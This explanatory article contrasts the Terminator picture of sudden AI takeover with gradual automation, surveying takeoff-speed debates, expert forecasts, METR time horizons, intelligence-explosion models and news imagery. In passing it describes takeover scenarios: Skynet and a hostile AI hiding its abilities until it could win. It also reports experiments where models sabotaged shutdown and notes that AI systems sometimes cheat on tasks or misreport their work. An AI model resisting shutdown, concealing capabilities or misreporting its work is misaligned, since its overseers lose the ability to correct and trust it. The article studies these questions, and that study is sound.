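# Sudden machine takeover or gradual automation: how the public forms its expectations of AI timelines, and how researchers try to correct them

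## Sudden takeover and gradual automation: the two pictures

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence (AI) will reach a given level of ability, such as doing most paid work as well as people do. Researchers build these forecasts from expert surveys, past trends and models of computing power, and some governments and companies use them to plan. Most people form their expectations from news, conversation and stories. One of the most familiar is James Cameron's film *The Terminator* (1984), in which a machine turns on its makers and nearly wipes out humanity. Much of the research describes a slower change, in which AI improves in steps and takes over work one task at a time.

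Public expectations can matter even when they are wrong. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) uses the old example of a bank run, in which customers who believe a sound bank is about to fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail. He argues that the expectation of advanced AI could disrupt societies in a similar way, in addition to any disruption from the technology itself. His argument rests on social theory and historical analogy, so it gives a reason to study expectations but does not measure their effect.

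### Skynet's three and a half weeks

In the first film, Kyle Reese, a soldier sent back from 2029, tells Sarah Connor that the American military trusted its defence to a computer network called Skynet. He says the network became intelligent, saw all people as a threat and "decided our fate in a microsecond", and that nuclear war followed.

*Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991) gives the takeover exact dates. Skynet goes online on August 4, 1997, and humans no longer make decisions in strategic defence. It learns quickly and becomes self-aware at 2:14 a.m. on August 29. Its operators panic and try to shut it down. Skynet responds by launching missiles at Russia, correctly expecting Russia to fire back at the United States. Nuclear war begins 25 days after Skynet is switched on, and almost all the damage comes at the end. This is a sudden takeover, meaning that machines seize control from humans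 within hours, days or weeks.

The military setting makes the speed believable. Bangor University's *The Terminator at 40* (2024) connects the film with Ronald Reagan's presidency and his plans for strategic defence. A machine that already controls nuclear weapons could cause a catastrophe with one decision, whereas a machine without them would first have to acquire comparable power, which might take much longer.

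*Terminator 2* also shows some gradual automation, which is easy to overlook. Before the disaster, Cyberdyne, the company behind Skynet, becomes the military's largest supplier of computer systems. Its computers fly stealth bombers perfectly without crews, and Congress then funds Skynet. People hand over one military task after another because the machines do each one well, and the sudden disaster comes only after that.

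VICE's *Terminator Got the AI Takeover Wrong* criticizes the films for making doomsday "big and loud" and for always having the machine make the final decision about humanity. The essayist worries more about the people who build and direct AI, but concedes that Cameron had a point about machines resisting shutdown. In experiments by Palisade Research, a safety group, some models sabotaged attempts to shut them down. Those results make that step of the plot less fanciful, but they don't support the next step, in which resistance to a shutdown becomes a war within minutes.

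### A job that goes piece by piece

Gradual automation means that AI takes over tasks and jobs step by step, over years or decades. A researcher at an AI company, for example, writes code, runs experiments, reads the results and chooses what to try next. Participants in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) broadly agreed on how AI would take over this work.

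At first, AI tools only speed the researcher up. One participant expected a tool like Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, but one that would make their coding several times faster. People still check what the tools produce, which limits the pace. Later, the systems complete whole parts of a project without help while the researcher sets its direction. Eventually they run complete research cycles, from idea to result. If each of these changes takes a year or more, nobody will be able to name the day the machine took over the job, and researchers may well keep their job title after most of their original tasks have been automated.

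When machines took over tasks in the past, people usually moved on to other work. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that this pattern might not hold for AI. Earlier machines wove cloth, washed clothes or did arithmetic. A calculator still needed someone who knew which sum to do and what the answer meant, but AI can increasingly supply that judgement too. If AI competes across nearly all mental work, it will also compete for the jobs that displaced workers would have moved to.

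### Four questions inside each picture

Each picture combines answers to four separate questions: when advanced AI arrives, how fast it improves after that, how people lose their jobs or their control, and how bad the result is. Speed is the most obvious difference between the two. In *Terminator 2*, advanced AI arrives in 1997 and improves within weeks, and most of humanity dies in a nuclear attack. The researcher's story gives no date. The change comes through ordinary employment, and the outcome is open, since the researcher could end up out of work or in charge of a hundred AI systems.

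Researchers use the term "takeoff speed" for how fast AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. This speed is independent of when AI reaches human level. One person may expect human-level AI in 2080 and a leap far past it within a week, while another may expect it in 2030, followed by twenty years of modest improvement. The first forecast is more like *The Terminator*, even though its date is later. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, likewise separates three disputes: how far current methods can go, how quickly AI will spread through society, and how quickly its abilities will grow.

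Kulveit and colleagues describe a slow takeover that requires no revolt or jump in AI ability. They start from the fact that economies and states have always needed people. Pay for labour makes up about 60% of American economic output, and consumer spending is around 70% of it, so firms depend on people to make things and to buy them. Governments depend on people for taxes. Once AI does the work more cheaply, most income no longer goes to workers, and a state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. A firm that insists on close human oversight loses business to rivals that do not. Each loss makes the others harder to reverse, because companies that grow rich on AI can use their money to influence politics and public opinion. The endpoint is a form of loss of control in which AI systems operate outside human authority and people cannot readily regain it.

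The same route at the same speed could still lead to better or worse outcomes. In the milder version, people stay wealthy through shares or government payments while machines make more and more of the economic decisions. In the severe version, AI outbids people for land and energy until many cannot meet their basic needs, and Kulveit and colleagues think human extinction is a plausible end. They describe a chain of mechanisms without giving dates or a probability, and a reader can accept the early steps without accepting the last.

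A gradual decline can also end in a sudden collapse. In a scenario that Jedlička examines, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh imagines manipulation, surveillance, security threats and economic disruption weakening a society for years until a shock makes it collapse.

Automation can be fast. If AI systems could carry out complete research cycles, they could help build better AI systems, which would do the same sooner. Researchers call a rapid loop of this kind an intelligence explosion. All but two participants in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* were comfortable discussing or speculating about one as though it followed naturally from automated AI research, but they differed widely on when it would start and how fast it would proceed. If such systems were for sale, firms might give them most office work within two years while managers, courts and elected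 governments stayed in charge, which would be very fast automation without any takeover.

### The arrival of what?

A forecast date means little unless the forecaster says what is supposed to happen by then. Forecasters use three different terms for this. One is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which loosely means AI that matches or exceeds humans across most intellectual work. Definitions vary; Sarma and colleagues, for example, use the term for systems that can do most economically valuable work, in a wide range of fields, at or above human level.

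High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is the usual term in expert surveys. The largest of these, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023. It defined HLMI as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". An earlier survey, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), used the same words. But the term doesn't mean the same thing in every survey. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) set a much lower bar for HLMI, requiring only that machines do the work "at least as well as a typical human".

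Transformative AI means AI whose effects on work and society are as large as those of the industrial revolution.

Many people would use the term AGI for a system that writes software, drafts contracts and diagnoses illness better than professionals do, even if it could not wire a house. It would fall short of HLMI as Grace and colleagues define it, because their definition covers every task, including wiring a house. And it would transform very little until firms and hospitals used it. Grace and colleagues told their respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption", so a machine that could drive every lorry would count for that task even if no haulage company had bought one. It is therefore a mistake to read the resulting date as the year in which lorry drivers lose their jobs.

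Small changes in wording can shift forecasts by decades. When Grace and colleagues asked about the automation of all occupations instead of all tasks, the date by which researchers saw an even chance of it happening was about seventy years later. The two events sound almost identical, and the survey team could not explain the gap. But differing definitions do not explain every disagreement. Sarma and colleagues point out that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, still reach very different conclusions.

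### Why "50% by 2040" does not mean 2040

A forecaster who answers carefully gives probabilities for several dates. Suppose that one of them gives AGI these chances:

| By the end of | Chance that AGI has arrived |
|---|---|
| 2030 | 10% |
| 2039 | 47% |
| 2040 | 50% |
| 2070 | 80% |

Her median forecast is 2040, meaning that she gives a 50% chance that AGI arrives by then. She gives only a 3% chance (50% minus 47%) that it arrives in 2040 itself, and a 20% chance that it arrives after 2070 or never. An editor who shortens this to "AGI in 2040" presents a wide range of possible dates as a prediction of a single year.

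The median also doesn't show how sure a forecaster is. A second forecaster might give AGI a 10% chance of arriving by 2038, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2042. Both have a median of 2040, but only the first sees a substantial chance of AGI by 2030, so only she has much reason to want precautions in place by then.

A group's median is its middle answer. If five people have personal medians of 2030, 2035, 2040, 2060 and 2100, the group median is 2040. The average is 2053 because the late answers raise it without changing the median.

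Grace and colleagues summarised their respondents in another way. They fitted a smooth curve to the three pairs of a year and a probability that each respondent supplied, using the gamma distribution, which can extend to very late dates. They then averaged the curves and found the year at which the average reached 50%. This kind of average can hide disagreement. If three people give chances of 90%, 50% and 10% by 2040, the average is 50%, which two of the three think is badly wrong. But the averaged curve does show the spread of dates. The survey's combined forecast gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047.

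Sarma and colleagues accordingly advise governments to use forecasts to decide which futures to prepare for, instead of planning around a single date.

### Two claims to test

Complaints about the Terminator image are mostly about fear and distrust of AI, though they often lead to the claim that films make people expect AI too soon. When *Terminator: Dark Fate* came out in 2019, a BBC article asked whether it might do for AI what *Jaws* did for sharks. The World Economic Forum's *Return of the killer robots* (2019) repeats the question, along with the concern that the film could raise public worry about AI without improving understanding. Connolly, in *How Hollywood Skews Our Understanding of AI*, argues that killer robots on screen make the public distrust the Pentagon's AI projects, even though it readily accepts Siri and Alexa. She offers no survey to show that films are the cause. Fear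 or distrust of AI also doesn't show when people expect it to arrive. A person can dread a robot uprising but not expect it until the twenty-third century, or look forward to AI taking over office work next year.

To support the claim about dates, a study would have to show that people expect advanced AI earlier than they have reason to, and that films are responsible. The first part requires a standard of comparison, usually expert opinion, which can change quickly. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date by which researchers gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving moved thirteen years earlier. The same public forecast could therefore have been too early by the 2022 survey and about right by the 2023 one.

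The literature on catastrophic risk from AI gives little support to the other claim, that researchers agree on gradual progress and the sudden picture comes from Hollywood. Jedlička treats rapid takeover as the conventional account in that literature, from the work of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom to scenarios published in 2025, and the gradual accounts as more recent. Kulveit and colleagues also present their slow scenario as a departure from the usual one. Jedlička criticises the gradual accounts for describing societies that slide towards disaster without serious opposition. He expects conflict, reversals and abrupt turns. These authors make up a small part of AI research, so their disagreement cannot show how opinion divides across the field. But it does mean that a campaign to replace the sudden picture with the gradual one might replace one disputed forecast with another.

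## What researchers expect about dates and speed

The argument for a sudden jump in AI is older than the Terminator films. Irving John Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, made it in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966; many writers date it to 1965). The paper begins with the claim that human survival depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine, which Good defined as one that far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could then do the same. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and regarded it as beyond question.

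### How much each improvement buys

Good's argument leaves out how much better each machine is than the one before, and how long each takes to build. If each new design brings a smaller gain than the last, the process may slow to a stop. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the best-known advocate of the sudden view, tried to state the problem precisely in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013).

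He borrowed the multiplication factor, k, from nuclear physics. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms, and k is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. For AI, k would be the further improvement that one unit of improvement makes possible. If the first improvement is worth 1 unit and k is 0.5, the next is worth half a unit, the one after that a quarter, and the total never exceeds 2 units. The total approaches 10 units if k is 0.9 and grows without limit if k is 1 or more.

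Yudkowsky sketched a future for each range. Below 1, there is an "intelligence fizzle", in which even a machine as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann achieves little because earlier scientists have already made the easy discoveries. Slightly above 1, AI does more and more of the economy's mental work, and economic growth gradually speeds up. Well above 1, the first AI that can keep improving itself does so quickly, by rewriting its own software or by buying or stealing more computers.

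The length of each round matters as much as k. In the first self-sustaining nuclear reaction, in Chicago in December 1942, k was 1.0006 and the neutron count doubled every two minutes. It rose that slowly only because 0.6% of the neutrons came out late. If the other neutrons alone had produced the same k, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second. An AI that must wait for new chip factories is more like the Chicago pile, while one that needs only better software could go through its rounds far faster. Yudkowsky did not offer the pile as evidence about AI. Enrico Fermi, who ran the experiment, could calculate beforehand when the reaction would sustain itself, and nobody can do that for a self-improving program.

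His evidence for a high k came mainly from human evolution. Our ancestors' brains became much more capable without each gain taking longer to evolve than the last. People have also never been able to use the gains from farming, science or computing to rebuild their own brains, as an AI might. In his illustration, the AI works out how proteins fold, orders custom proteins from laboratories and uses them to build microscopic factories.

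In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky remarked that AlphaFold 2, a specialised system, was good enough to start replacing other ways of finding protein shapes. It reached that level without redesigning itself. An ability he had placed late in an intelligence explosion can therefore arrive without one, though this doesn't refute the general argument.

### Hanson and the comic-book villain

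The economist Robin Hanson debated Yudkowsky on a blog in 2008. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson expected AI to resemble the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Gears led to steam engines, which led to railways, and the world changed within decades, though nobody could name the day industrialisation happened.

Yudkowsky, in *Whence Your Abstractions?*, objected that anyone who puts farming, industry and self-improving AI into one category has almost assumed the conclusion. Farmers and engineers changed their tools and methods but not the human brain, whereas a self-improving AI would change the thing that does the inventing. Hanson replied that his categories came from research on economic growth, where thousands of researchers had tested them over decades.

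Hanson argued mainly against the idea that one small team could overtake everyone else. In *The Age of Em*, he wrote that this scenario "looks suspiciously like a super-villain comic book plot" (quoted in Muehlhauser, 2016, *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*). The team would have to find an enormous improvement in software design and keep it secret. Within days to months, its AI would then have to become better at innovation or theft than the rest of the world combined. Hanson objected that in sixty years of AI research, a system's overall design had mattered only modestly to its performance, that most research progress does not come from a few geniuses, and that humans overtook other primates mainly by sharing culture. Muehlhauser, who admires the book, agreed with a reader that the works Hanson cites support his claims much less strongly than his confident phrasing suggests.

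Hanson later put the probability of such a scenario at "much less than one percent" in *What are reasonable AI fears?* (2023). He reasons that it needs a technical advance that arrives in one large step, improves abilities across the board and stays secret inside one project, and that each of these is rare. If each had a one in ten chance and they were independent, all three would occur together once in a thousand cases. They may not be independent, though, because a discovery about general intelligence would probably improve many abilities at once, and a company that made one would have strong reasons to hide it.

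The gradual change Hanson expects would still be very fast. Yudkowsky's 2013 paper cites a 1998 forecast by Hanson in which AI eventually makes the world economy double in a month to a year.

### Christiano's test

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, restated the gradual case in a 2018 essay, *Takeoff speeds*, and proposed a way to tell the two views apart. He predicted that world output would double over some complete four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. World output now grows a little under 3% a year, doubling about every 25 years. Doubling in four years would take growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year would take 100%. Christiano therefore expects several years of record growth before output doubles in a single year.

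He reasons that anyone who can build an extremely capable AI could have built a slightly less capable one a little earlier, and that the weaker one would already be very valuable. On this view, a "slow" takeoff brings large effects sooner, because AI transforms the economy before it becomes extremely capable.

The word "slow" can mislead because researchers define it differently. AI Impacts, a research project that collects evidence on AI timelines, compares Christiano's test with the definitions in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom's slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, his moderate one months or years, and his fast one minutes to days. The slow takeoff Christiano predicts would count as moderate on that scale. Astral Codex Ten reports that he still gives a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

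World output may also be a poor warning signal. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* points out that AI could improve steadily but have little effect on the economy until it was about to become transformative. Yudkowsky expects growth of about 5% a year until AI kills everyone, with no boom beforehand. In his view, regulators would delay self-driving cars and new vaccines however quickly AI designed them, but a hostile AI would not wait for approval. It might also hide its abilities until it could win, so the public would see little change before it acted.

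A report from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, avoids part of this problem by measuring ability instead of output. It defines takeoff as the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of mental tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that could automate all of them. A long approval process for driverless lorries would affect Christiano's measure but not this one.

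A slow takeoff would give governments time to see what was coming and researchers time to test their safety methods on weaker systems. But governments and researchers would also have to deal with many competing companies and states, none of them in control. A fast takeoff would give almost no warning, so researchers would need to have their safety methods ready before the system existed.

### Chimpanzees and nearly finished aeroplanes

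Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree most over what a nearly finished technology can do. Christiano's argument works only if a slightly weaker AI has only a slightly smaller effect. Yudkowsky thinks this is often untrue. He argues that chimpanzees have most of the brain machinery that humans have, but they don't get a tenth of the way to the Moon. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their *Flyer*, but none was a working aeroplane that flew 80% slower.

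Christiano replies that evolution selected chimpanzees for surviving as chimpanzees, not for making technology, which left room for an easy change that made their descendants far better engineers. AI companies, by contrast, look for useful abilities, and they would try any easy change that made a product ten times better as soon as they could. Astral Codex Ten compares evolution to a company that designs brilliant products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. Opening one would make its sales leap, but few real companies lack a sales department.

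Yudkowsky concedes part of this. Because developers are aiming at general ability, he expects the path to differ at least somewhat from evolution's. But humans evolved brains suited to chipping stone and outwitting each other, and those same brains could also design nuclear plants. So a small change in design can open up many skills at once, and he thinks developers might come across such a change before weaker systems have transformed the economy.

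Christiano and Yudkowsky have the same disagreement about AI that improves AI. Christiano says that before any system is great at this work, others will be mediocre at it and speed up research by a smaller amount. Yudkowsky answers that feedback loops are not so gradual. In a nuclear pile, a tiny increase in the neutron multiplication factor k, from 0.999 to 1.001, hugely increases the output. He adds that the mediocre systems might come five days before the great ones instead of five years.

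Astral Codex Ten sided mostly with Christiano. It argued that AI had already begun to help with AI research through Codex, an early coding assistant, and that anyone who predicts a sudden jump after a long period of gradual progress needs positive evidence for it. Companies now report that AI systems do a substantial share of AI research under supervision. This partly supports the blog's view, because Christiano expected such an intermediate stage, but Yudkowsky's threshold could still lie ahead.

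The two men struggled to name a prediction they could test soon, because both expected years of steady progress and disagreed about how it would end. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave Christiano's four-year doubling a 69% chance of coming first, down about four points after the debate.

### Two slow futures

Forecasts that reject an intelligence explosion can still be either reassuring or frightening. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet. They distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it, and adopting those products, which is usually the slowest stage. Factories took decades to gain much from electric motors because owners first had to rearrange their buildings and retrain their staff. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's largest economic effects to take decades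 too, especially where mistakes can kill, and expect many people to move into jobs directing and checking AI systems.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues also expect change to come through ordinary institutions. They describe people losing influence without any coup, as firms and states stop needing their labour. But they reach nearly the opposite conclusion about safety from Narayanan and Kapoor, who think slow adoption gives courts, regulators and employers time to respond. Kulveit and colleagues expect those institutions to weaken over the same years, because each comes to depend less on the people it serves.

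Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with Kulveit and colleagues about whether organisations will keep people in charge when doing so costs money. Narayanan and Kapoor can point to aviation and medicine, where law and liability make human checks worth paying for. Kulveit and colleagues can point to competition between firms and between states, which rewards whoever removes the slowest part of a process. Neither account shows how strong each pressure will be across a whole economy, so a person who has learned only that AI will arrive gradually doesn't know whether to feel relieved.

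### From two days of work to a week

Much of the recent argument about speed relies on a measure from METR, a research group that tests AI systems. Its time horizon is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, where length is the time a skilled person needs. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, that take from seconds to many hours. It then runs each AI model on the same tasks and fits a curve to the results, which usually shows success falling as the tasks get longer. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's 50% time horizon. A two-hour horizon refers to the time people need for the tasks, and the model may finish much sooner.

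METR estimated a horizon of about three and a half minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. In May 2026, it reported a horizon of at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and faster towards the end of that period. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, though this figure predates a correction that lowered some recent values. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) put the doubling time at roughly four months.

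Suppose the horizon is 16 hours, or two working days. A task that takes a person a 40-hour week is 2.5 times as long, or about 1.3 doublings away. AI would reach such tasks in about 5 months if the horizon doubles every four months, and in about 9 months if it doubles every seven.

A consultant whose assignments each take a week could honestly describe AI progress as sudden, even though a researcher looking at METR's graph could honestly call it gradual. If the horizon doubles every four months, it was only two hours one year before it reached 16 hours. An AI system at the two-hour stage could help her with parts of an assignment but would rarely finish a whole one. About seventeen months after that stage, AI finishes half of her assignments. Each doubling takes as long as the last, but most of the change she sees comes in the final few months, when AI becomes able to complete whole assignments.

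The example starts at the limit of reliable measurement, since METR calls values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. A 50% success rate is also a low standard for paid work. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the same Mythos model had an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes, at most a fifth of its 50% horizon. And METR's tasks have clear instructions and success criteria, which a consultant's assignments often lack.

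### What the surveys found

Expert surveys ask about dates directly. The answers below are not interchangeable, because the surveys asked different people about different events.

| Survey | Event | Year for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, late 2023 | HLMI | 2047 |
| Grace and colleagues, late 2023 | Full automation of labour | 2116 |
| AI Impacts, published September 2026 | HLMI | 2042 |
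| LEAP experts, April–May 2026 | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 |
| LEAP superforecasters, April–May 2026 | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2047 |

The survey by Grace and colleagues is one of a series that AI Impacts runs among researchers who publish at leading AI conferences and in leading journals. *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015), a list that AI Impacts has kept up to date, reports 1,714 respondents for the 2023 forecast of HLMI, a response rate of 15%, and a 90% chance of HLMI by 2186. AI Impacts warns that AI researchers may be too optimistic about their field, since optimists are the most likely to join it. But researchers also know the technology better than almost anyone else, so there is no simple way to correct for this bias.

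The gap between 2047 and 2116 comes from asking about every occupation (full automation of labour) instead of every task (HLMI). Occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task could do every job, and full automation should come no later than HLMI. The effect also appeared in the 2016 survey, where AI Impacts found dates of at least 2056 with the wording about tasks and at least 2106 with the wording about occupations.

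One plausible but unproven explanation is that the occupation questions led people to consider particular jobs, and so to think of obstacles that "every task" does not bring to mind. An editor could cite the same survey for a headline saying "this generation" or one saying "next century". In AI Impacts' 2026 survey, the HLMI date was five years earlier than in 2023, a change much smaller than the gap between the dates produced by the two wordings.

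The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys a wider range of experts, including AI scientists, people from industry, economists and policy researchers. It also surveys superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, it asked about a commercially available AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The AI must do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each job, at no more than five times the cost of a person.

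Panelists estimated the chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such an AI existed. They also estimated the year in which this would happen if it did. The median expert gave an 80% chance and the year 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median answers were 80% and 2047.

These dates assume that AGI arrives this century, and a report that experts "expect AGI by 2050" omits that condition. Someone who gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving this century, and a 50% chance of arriving by 2050 if it does, gives it only a 40% chance of arriving by 2050 overall. With LEAP's other dates, their overall median falls in the late 2050s.

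HLMI is in most respects harder to reach than AGI, since it includes physical work and requires machines to be cheaper than people. AI Impacts' respondents still expected it sooner than LEAP's experts expected AGI, so definitions alone are unlikely to explain the difference. The two surveys reached different kinds of experts, and LEAP's panelists also had to allow for the time their colleagues would take to agree that AGI had arrived.

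LEAP's experts also expected slower progress than METR's trend implies. The median expert expected AI to reach an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it by 2028. The horizon was an hour and a half when the survey opened, and experts expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. The Mythos result raised it to 3.1 hours with more than seven months of the year left. From that point, the horizon would reach eight hours in less than six months if it doubled every four months, and in less than ten if it doubled every seven. The experts may have expected the trend to slow, or they may have trusted it less than its supporters do.

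### When AI works on AI

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026) revisits the old argument about AI self-improvement using company data. It defines an intelligence explosion as AI speeding up its own progress so much that years of advances fit into months or less. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the field, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, whose companies are trying to automate AI research. They think an explosion is possible but do not claim that one is certain.

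Their argument concerns software, because a better program can be used almost at once to develop the next one, whereas better chips need factories that take years to build. They estimate that once AI reaches expert level at about today's running costs, one leading company's computers could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. Such companies now employ thousands. The whole process could take place inside large, well-known firms that have enormous resources, unlike the secret team that Hanson mocked.

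The evidence that automation has begun comes largely from those firms. Anthropic reports that AI's share of its approved code rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. It also reports that the share of research work AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. Chan and colleagues add that, by some tentative extrapolations, AI will complete months-long research projects by mid-2028. They also note that AI systems sometimes cheat on tasks or misreport their work, and that GPT-6 fails some debugging problems that OpenAI's experienced researchers can solve in hours or days.

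Whether automation leads to an explosion depends on r, the return to research effort, which plays much the same role as Yudkowsky's k. Roughly, r is the number of times software doubles in efficiency when total research effort doubles once. If AI does all the research, better software means more researchers. In that case, progress fades if r is below 1, because discoveries get harder more quickly than the workforce grows. Progress continues at a constant rate if r is exactly 1 and accelerates if r is above 1.

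Chan and colleagues cite estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. In the simplest model, where researchers never duplicate each other's work and nothing else runs short, each doubling is about 11% quicker than the one before if r is 1.2, and about 28% quicker if r is 1.9. They calculate that if r stayed in this range, progress would be ten times faster within about a year and a half. They stress that these estimates come from limited data and simplified models.

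Other constraints could also slow progress. Researchers need computing power to test ideas, and the available data suggest that software alone can't produce an explosion if larger models require proportionally larger experiments, though nobody outside the companies knows whether they do. Training a leading model can take three months or more, which limits how quickly one generation can follow another unless developers find ways around it. Some tasks may be hard to automate and delay the rest. Data may be scarce in fields such as biology, where an AI must wait for experiments, while in programming it can test its own work within minutes.

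*The economics of recursive self-improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, July 2026) examines these feedback loops as an economic problem. Chan and colleagues rely on it when they judge that the gains from automating AI research are not yet large enough to start an explosion, although newer systems are probably approaching that point. Such a threshold fits Yudkowsky's picture better than Christiano's, but Christiano's fits the period before it, when AI takes over a larger share of the work each month.

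The technology writer Ramez Naam objects that the acceleration is hard to find. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), he reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. If he is right, the rising share of code that AI writes may be weak evidence of faster research. Anthropic's figures and Naam's reading of OpenAI's results can both be correct, since they measure different things at different companies. An explosion would require AI to get better at the parts of research that limit progress, which the amount of code it writes doesn't measure.

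Even if AI software improved explosively, its effects might reach the rest of the world slowly. Chan and colleagues accept that laboratory experiments, supply chains and regulators would still delay the effects of superhuman AI, much as Narayanan and Kapoor argue about AI in general. They also think some dangers could arrive before the defences against them. AI might speed up the design of a virus and a vaccine equally, but the virus spreads by itself, while someone has to manufacture the vaccine and give it to each person.

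Forecasters who model this process give earlier dates than the surveys do. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. That milestone is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work, a much lower bar than HLMI. The dates in the group's next update were slightly earlier again. That update also notes that the group's original model used METR's time horizons to set the date for an automated coder, so any doubt about long horizons carries over to the forecast. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a further update, from November, under the title *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*.

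Better data could narrow the dispute. Chan and colleagues want companies to report how much of their research AI does, how fast their software improves, and how they divide spending between staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research. With those figures, outsiders could estimate r and look for the bottlenecks directly. Only the companies now have most of these figures, and their reporting is voluntary and uneven.

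## Robot pictures in AI news and the efforts to replace them

Regulators have few of these figures either. The Irish Times' *‘You should freak out’* (26 March 2026) reported that the European Commission had hired outside specialists to help its staff spot AI models slipping out of human control. One of them was METR, the group that measures time horizons. The photograph at the top of the story showed the Terminator's metal skull.

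### How a film prop ends up on a story about regulators

A language model can't be photographed because it is software, and the data centre it runs in would look much the same whatever its computers were doing. An editor can instead show the people involved, a screen, or a symbol of AI that readers will recognise. *More than humanoid robots and cyborgs?* (Leidecker-Sandmann, Lüders and colleagues, 2025) cites research suggesting that a picture's composition, emotion or symbolism may matter more in this choice than what it literally shows. By that standard the skull works well, because it is frightening and almost everyone knows where it comes from.

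The picture is also easy to get. Its credit lists the photographer, Attila Husejnow, and then SOPA Images, LightRocket and Getty Images. Getty runs a large commercial picture library, so an editor can license a picture of a Terminator skull as easily as a portrait of a commissioner.

The wording of a story can influence the search for a picture too. The Irish Times reporter began by writing that "a long, long way" separates ChatGPT's half-right answers from a Skynet-style attempt to wipe out humanity. The reporter was stressing the distance between the two, but an editor looking for picture ideas in that sentence would have found a reference to the Terminator films.

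*Visuals of AI in the military domain* (Nadibaidze, 2024) describes similar habits in coverage of autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. Academics and journalists often call them "killer robots", which seems to encourage editors to pick red-eyed humanoids from stock libraries. Some outlets print the humanoid with a caption explaining that killer robots do not look like this. Online journalism also relies heavily on free pictures. The American military puts its photographs in the public domain, which helps to explain why its MQ-9 Reaper drone appears with articles about autonomous weapons, although it isn't one. Researchers may get no say in the pictures that accompany their work.

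Opponents of autonomous weapons use robot imagery too. The campaign Stop Killer Robots has a robot mascot called David Wreckham, and diplomats arriving at a 2024 conference in Vienna on regulating the weapons walked past a cut-out of a metallic robot.

### What the skull adds and leaves out

Most of the events in the Irish Times story happen slowly. The EU's AI Act became law in 2024 and has been taking effect in stages. Its requirements include extra human checks when public bodies use AI to assess welfare claims or when companies use it to filter job applications. Late in 2025 the Commission awarded contracts for tools that will help officials judge how the risk from powerful models is changing. A reader who saw only the skull would expect killing machines, and one who remembered the films would expect them to attack within days or weeks.

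But the story also contains a sudden scenario, in which AI improves itself enough to leap ahead. Beth Barnes, the head of METR, suggests this could happen sooner than people would have said a year or two earlier. She told a podcast that, for someone young and healthy, an AI catastrophe might be the "highest mortality risk in the next few years". The skull illustrates that warning better than a photograph of the Commission's headquarters would.

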